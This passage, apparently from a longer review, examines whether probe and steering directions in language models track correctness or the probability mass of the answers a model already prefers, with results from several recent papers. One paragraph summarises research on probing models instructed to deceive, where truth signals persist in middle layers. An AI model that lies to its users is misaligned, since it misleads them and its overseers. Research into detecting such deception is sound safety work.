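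Sometimes a model's answers can be improved just by shifting its cut-off by a constant. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, because the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits was, on average, 4.6 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the cut-off. But that difference still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887.

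Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by subtracting a single constant, which they chose using arguments with other logical structures. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, moving the average to within 0.01 standard deviations of the cut-off and raising accuracy to 81.9% while largely preserving the order of the conclusions. The answers improved, so a constant shift is not always an artefact of the test set. But the model could already distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, so it would be wrong to say that its reasoning was repaired.

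### Directions that follow the model's preferred answer

Bigelow and colleagues still assume that a direction represents the concept it is named after. Yu and colleagues dispute this for directions labelled "correct", "safe" or "unbiased". Their answer-basin hypothesis is that these directions track the probability the model already gives each answer.

A model can give the same answer in many ways. Asked for 7 × 8, it might write "56" with probability 40%, "The answer is 56" with probability 25%, and various replies that end in 54 with a total probability of 35%. The answer's basin is the set of all replies that give that answer, and its mass is their total probability. Here 56 has a mass of 65% and 54 has 35%. For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues estimated the masses from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

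Models usually give correct answers more probability mass than wrong ones, so a probe for correctness and a probe for probability mass would mostly agree. To separate them, the researchers trained probes on selected pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model strongly preferred the correct answer in the aligned condition and the wrong answer in the conflicting condition. The correctness labels were accurate in both.

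They tested the probes on new questions about science, social bias and safety, using four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. Their baseline chose the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the aligned probe chose the correct answer more often than the baseline, and the conflicting probe chose it less often.

Yu and colleagues trained another set of probes only on wrong answers. From each of 100 questions, they took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass, and trained a probe to distinguish the two. They then counted how often the option the probe ranked highest, among all the options, was the correct answer.

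| Model | Science: probe | Science: baseline | Safety: probe | Safety: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.0% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.7% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.3% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 51.7% |

Beating this baseline does not mean that the probes contain information beyond the model's own preferences. The baseline scores each answer's text with no options listed, while the masses come from option letters with all the options listed, and the letters may be a better measure of what the model prefers.

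### The reversed steering effect

For the steering test, Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between correct and wrong answers across 100 questions about bias and 300 about safety. They added the resulting vectors to one model, Gemma-3-4B, on new questions. The vectors raised the log-probability of the answer the model already preferred by more than they raised the other answer's.

They had built these vectors only from questions on which the model preferred the correct answer. Let r be whatever the activations contain about correctness and g whatever they contain about mass. Then

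```
aligned questions:      correct − wrong = r + g
conflicting questions:  correct − wrong = r − g
```

The clinic contaminated the severity vector in the same way. The reversal shows that g matters more than r in the steering vectors, but not that r is zero. A better test would average the two differences to isolate r, then steer with the result.

Yu and colleagues built vectors from both kinds of question for two models, and in a two-dimensional plot they point in nearly opposite directions. But the plot shows only the directions in which the data vary most. If r were half as long as g and at right angles to it, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.6 and could look opposite, even though both contained the same correctness direction.

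The results on school mathematics are weaker. The researchers drew 128 worked solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had each probe choose one. The aligned probe was right on 78.7% of 188 questions and the conflicting probe on 70.7%. A probe that had learned to prefer improbable answers should have done much worse, although all 128 solutions to some questions may have been correct. The aligned probe also did better on each of four other models, but on Gemma-3-4B both probes beat the baseline.

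The hypothesis also dates only from a September 2026 paper, which had no known published reply or replication as of early October. The paper's most striking result, the reversed steering effect, comes from only that one small model.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Bigelow and colleagues predict that steering adds the same amount to a concept's log-odds, whatever they were beforehand. Yu and colleagues predict that steering along a direction of mass raises the probability of whichever answer was already more likely. The simplest such rule multiplies the log-odds by a constant. The table applies both rules to the three kinds of patient record from the earlier example.

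| Evidence in the record | Risk before steering | After adding 2.23 to the log-odds | After multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 93% | 65% |
| Ambiguous | 16% | 64% | 8% |
| Weak | 5% | 32% | 1% |

Adding a constant changes the prediction for ambiguous records, whereas multiplying changes no predictions because the favoured answer stays ahead. If all steering vectors only multiplied, steering could make a model more confident but never change its answer to a yes-or-no question.

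Some vectors do change answers. Yuan and Vlachos's vector reversed every answer on the contradiction items. In the persona experiments, the crossover point moved with the steering strength, so at some prompt lengths steering raised the average probability of the persona's answer from below 50% to above it. But Yu and colleagues make their prediction only for vectors that point toward the answer with more mass in the questions used to build them. A vector for a persona that the model rarely adopts would usually point toward the answer with less mass. The two accounts may therefore describe different vectors.

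They also concern different kinds of concept. A persona guides the model's answers to many questions, so a single belief could affect them all. "Correct" applies to a different answer for each question, and a model can favour the correct answer only to the extent that it can identify it.

Plotting each question's change in log-odds against its log-odds before steering would help to separate the accounts. A constant shift would give a horizontal line, while a vector that follows mass would give a rising line through zero. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over questions, and Yu and colleagues reported two broad groups, so neither result shows the shape of this line.

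### The case for reading directions as concepts

Differences in plausibility among wrong answers could also explain the results from the probes trained only on wrong answers. Asked which gas plants absorb from the air, a model would probably give "oxygen" more mass than "helium". A probe that learned to pick the more plausible of two wrong answers would also tend to pick the right answer. The direction could then represent the model's own estimate of what is correct, and the answer's mass could result from that estimate. An estimate of correctness is still a concept, even when it is mistaken. Yu and colleagues separate mass from the answer key, but not from the model's own estimate.

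To do that, researchers need cases in which the internal estimate and the output differ. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for them using about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models and added the true answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe to recognise correct answers and measured how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

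The probe ranked answers better than any of these scores did in all three models. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer probably has a probability mass below 0.3%, so a probe that only followed mass would have ranked it near the bottom.

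This is the best evidence that a direction can represent correctness itself, but Villuri and colleagues give two reasons for caution. When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, so a probe may be responding to what correct answers look like. In their own test, which asked for a "yes" or "no", the probe had only a small advantage over the output logits. Its AUC was 0.964 against 0.887 for the smallest model, and 0.989 against 0.980 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

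Deception separates the true answer from the model's output more sharply, because a model told to lie should give the false answer more probability. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model was following instructions to answer truthfully. The true answer and the required output always match in these cases, so a probe can't learn to tell them apart. When the model had to deceive, these probes still tracked the true answer at the middle layers and reversed only at later ones. This suggests that the middle layers contained the truth separately from the reply. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive examples where labelled ones exist, and ensuring that no output symbol always goes with the true answer. It also reports that the probes did not consistently rank actual lies in the models' own replies.

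Other results point toward the model's preferences. In conversations about factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the reading of a fixed probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports another way to get the wrong direction. A simple difference of averages captured whether a text was an answer at all, and only a contrast between correct and wrong answers separated the two well.

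A probe that transfers to new tasks could be tracking either correctness or mass. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on factual statements also worked on question answering and summarising, which a shared direction for either one would explain. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on measures of uncertainty could not separate correct from wrong answers. This is weaker evidence against the mass account than it seems, because uncertainty is a property of the whole question, while mass differs between its answers.

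A direction may also control behaviour without being the best representation of a concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares vectors that make a language model perform a task, such as naming opposites, across different formats of the task. The vectors that drove performance were nearly at right angles to each other when one came from an open-ended version of a task and the other from a multiple-choice version. Other vectors, built from mostly different attention heads, represented the concept more consistently across formats. An analyst would use the first kind to control the model in one format, but would need something closer to the second to claim that the model represents the concept.

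The correctness example still lacks an experiment like the matching used for the clinics. The analyst would train a probe on pairs of correct and wrong answers with equal mass, then test it on new pairs with equal mass, after checking that the wording alone does not reveal which answer is correct. If the probe still chose the correct answers, the direction would contain information that the mass does not. If it did no better than chance on a large test, "the answer the model prefers" would be a more faithful name for the direction.
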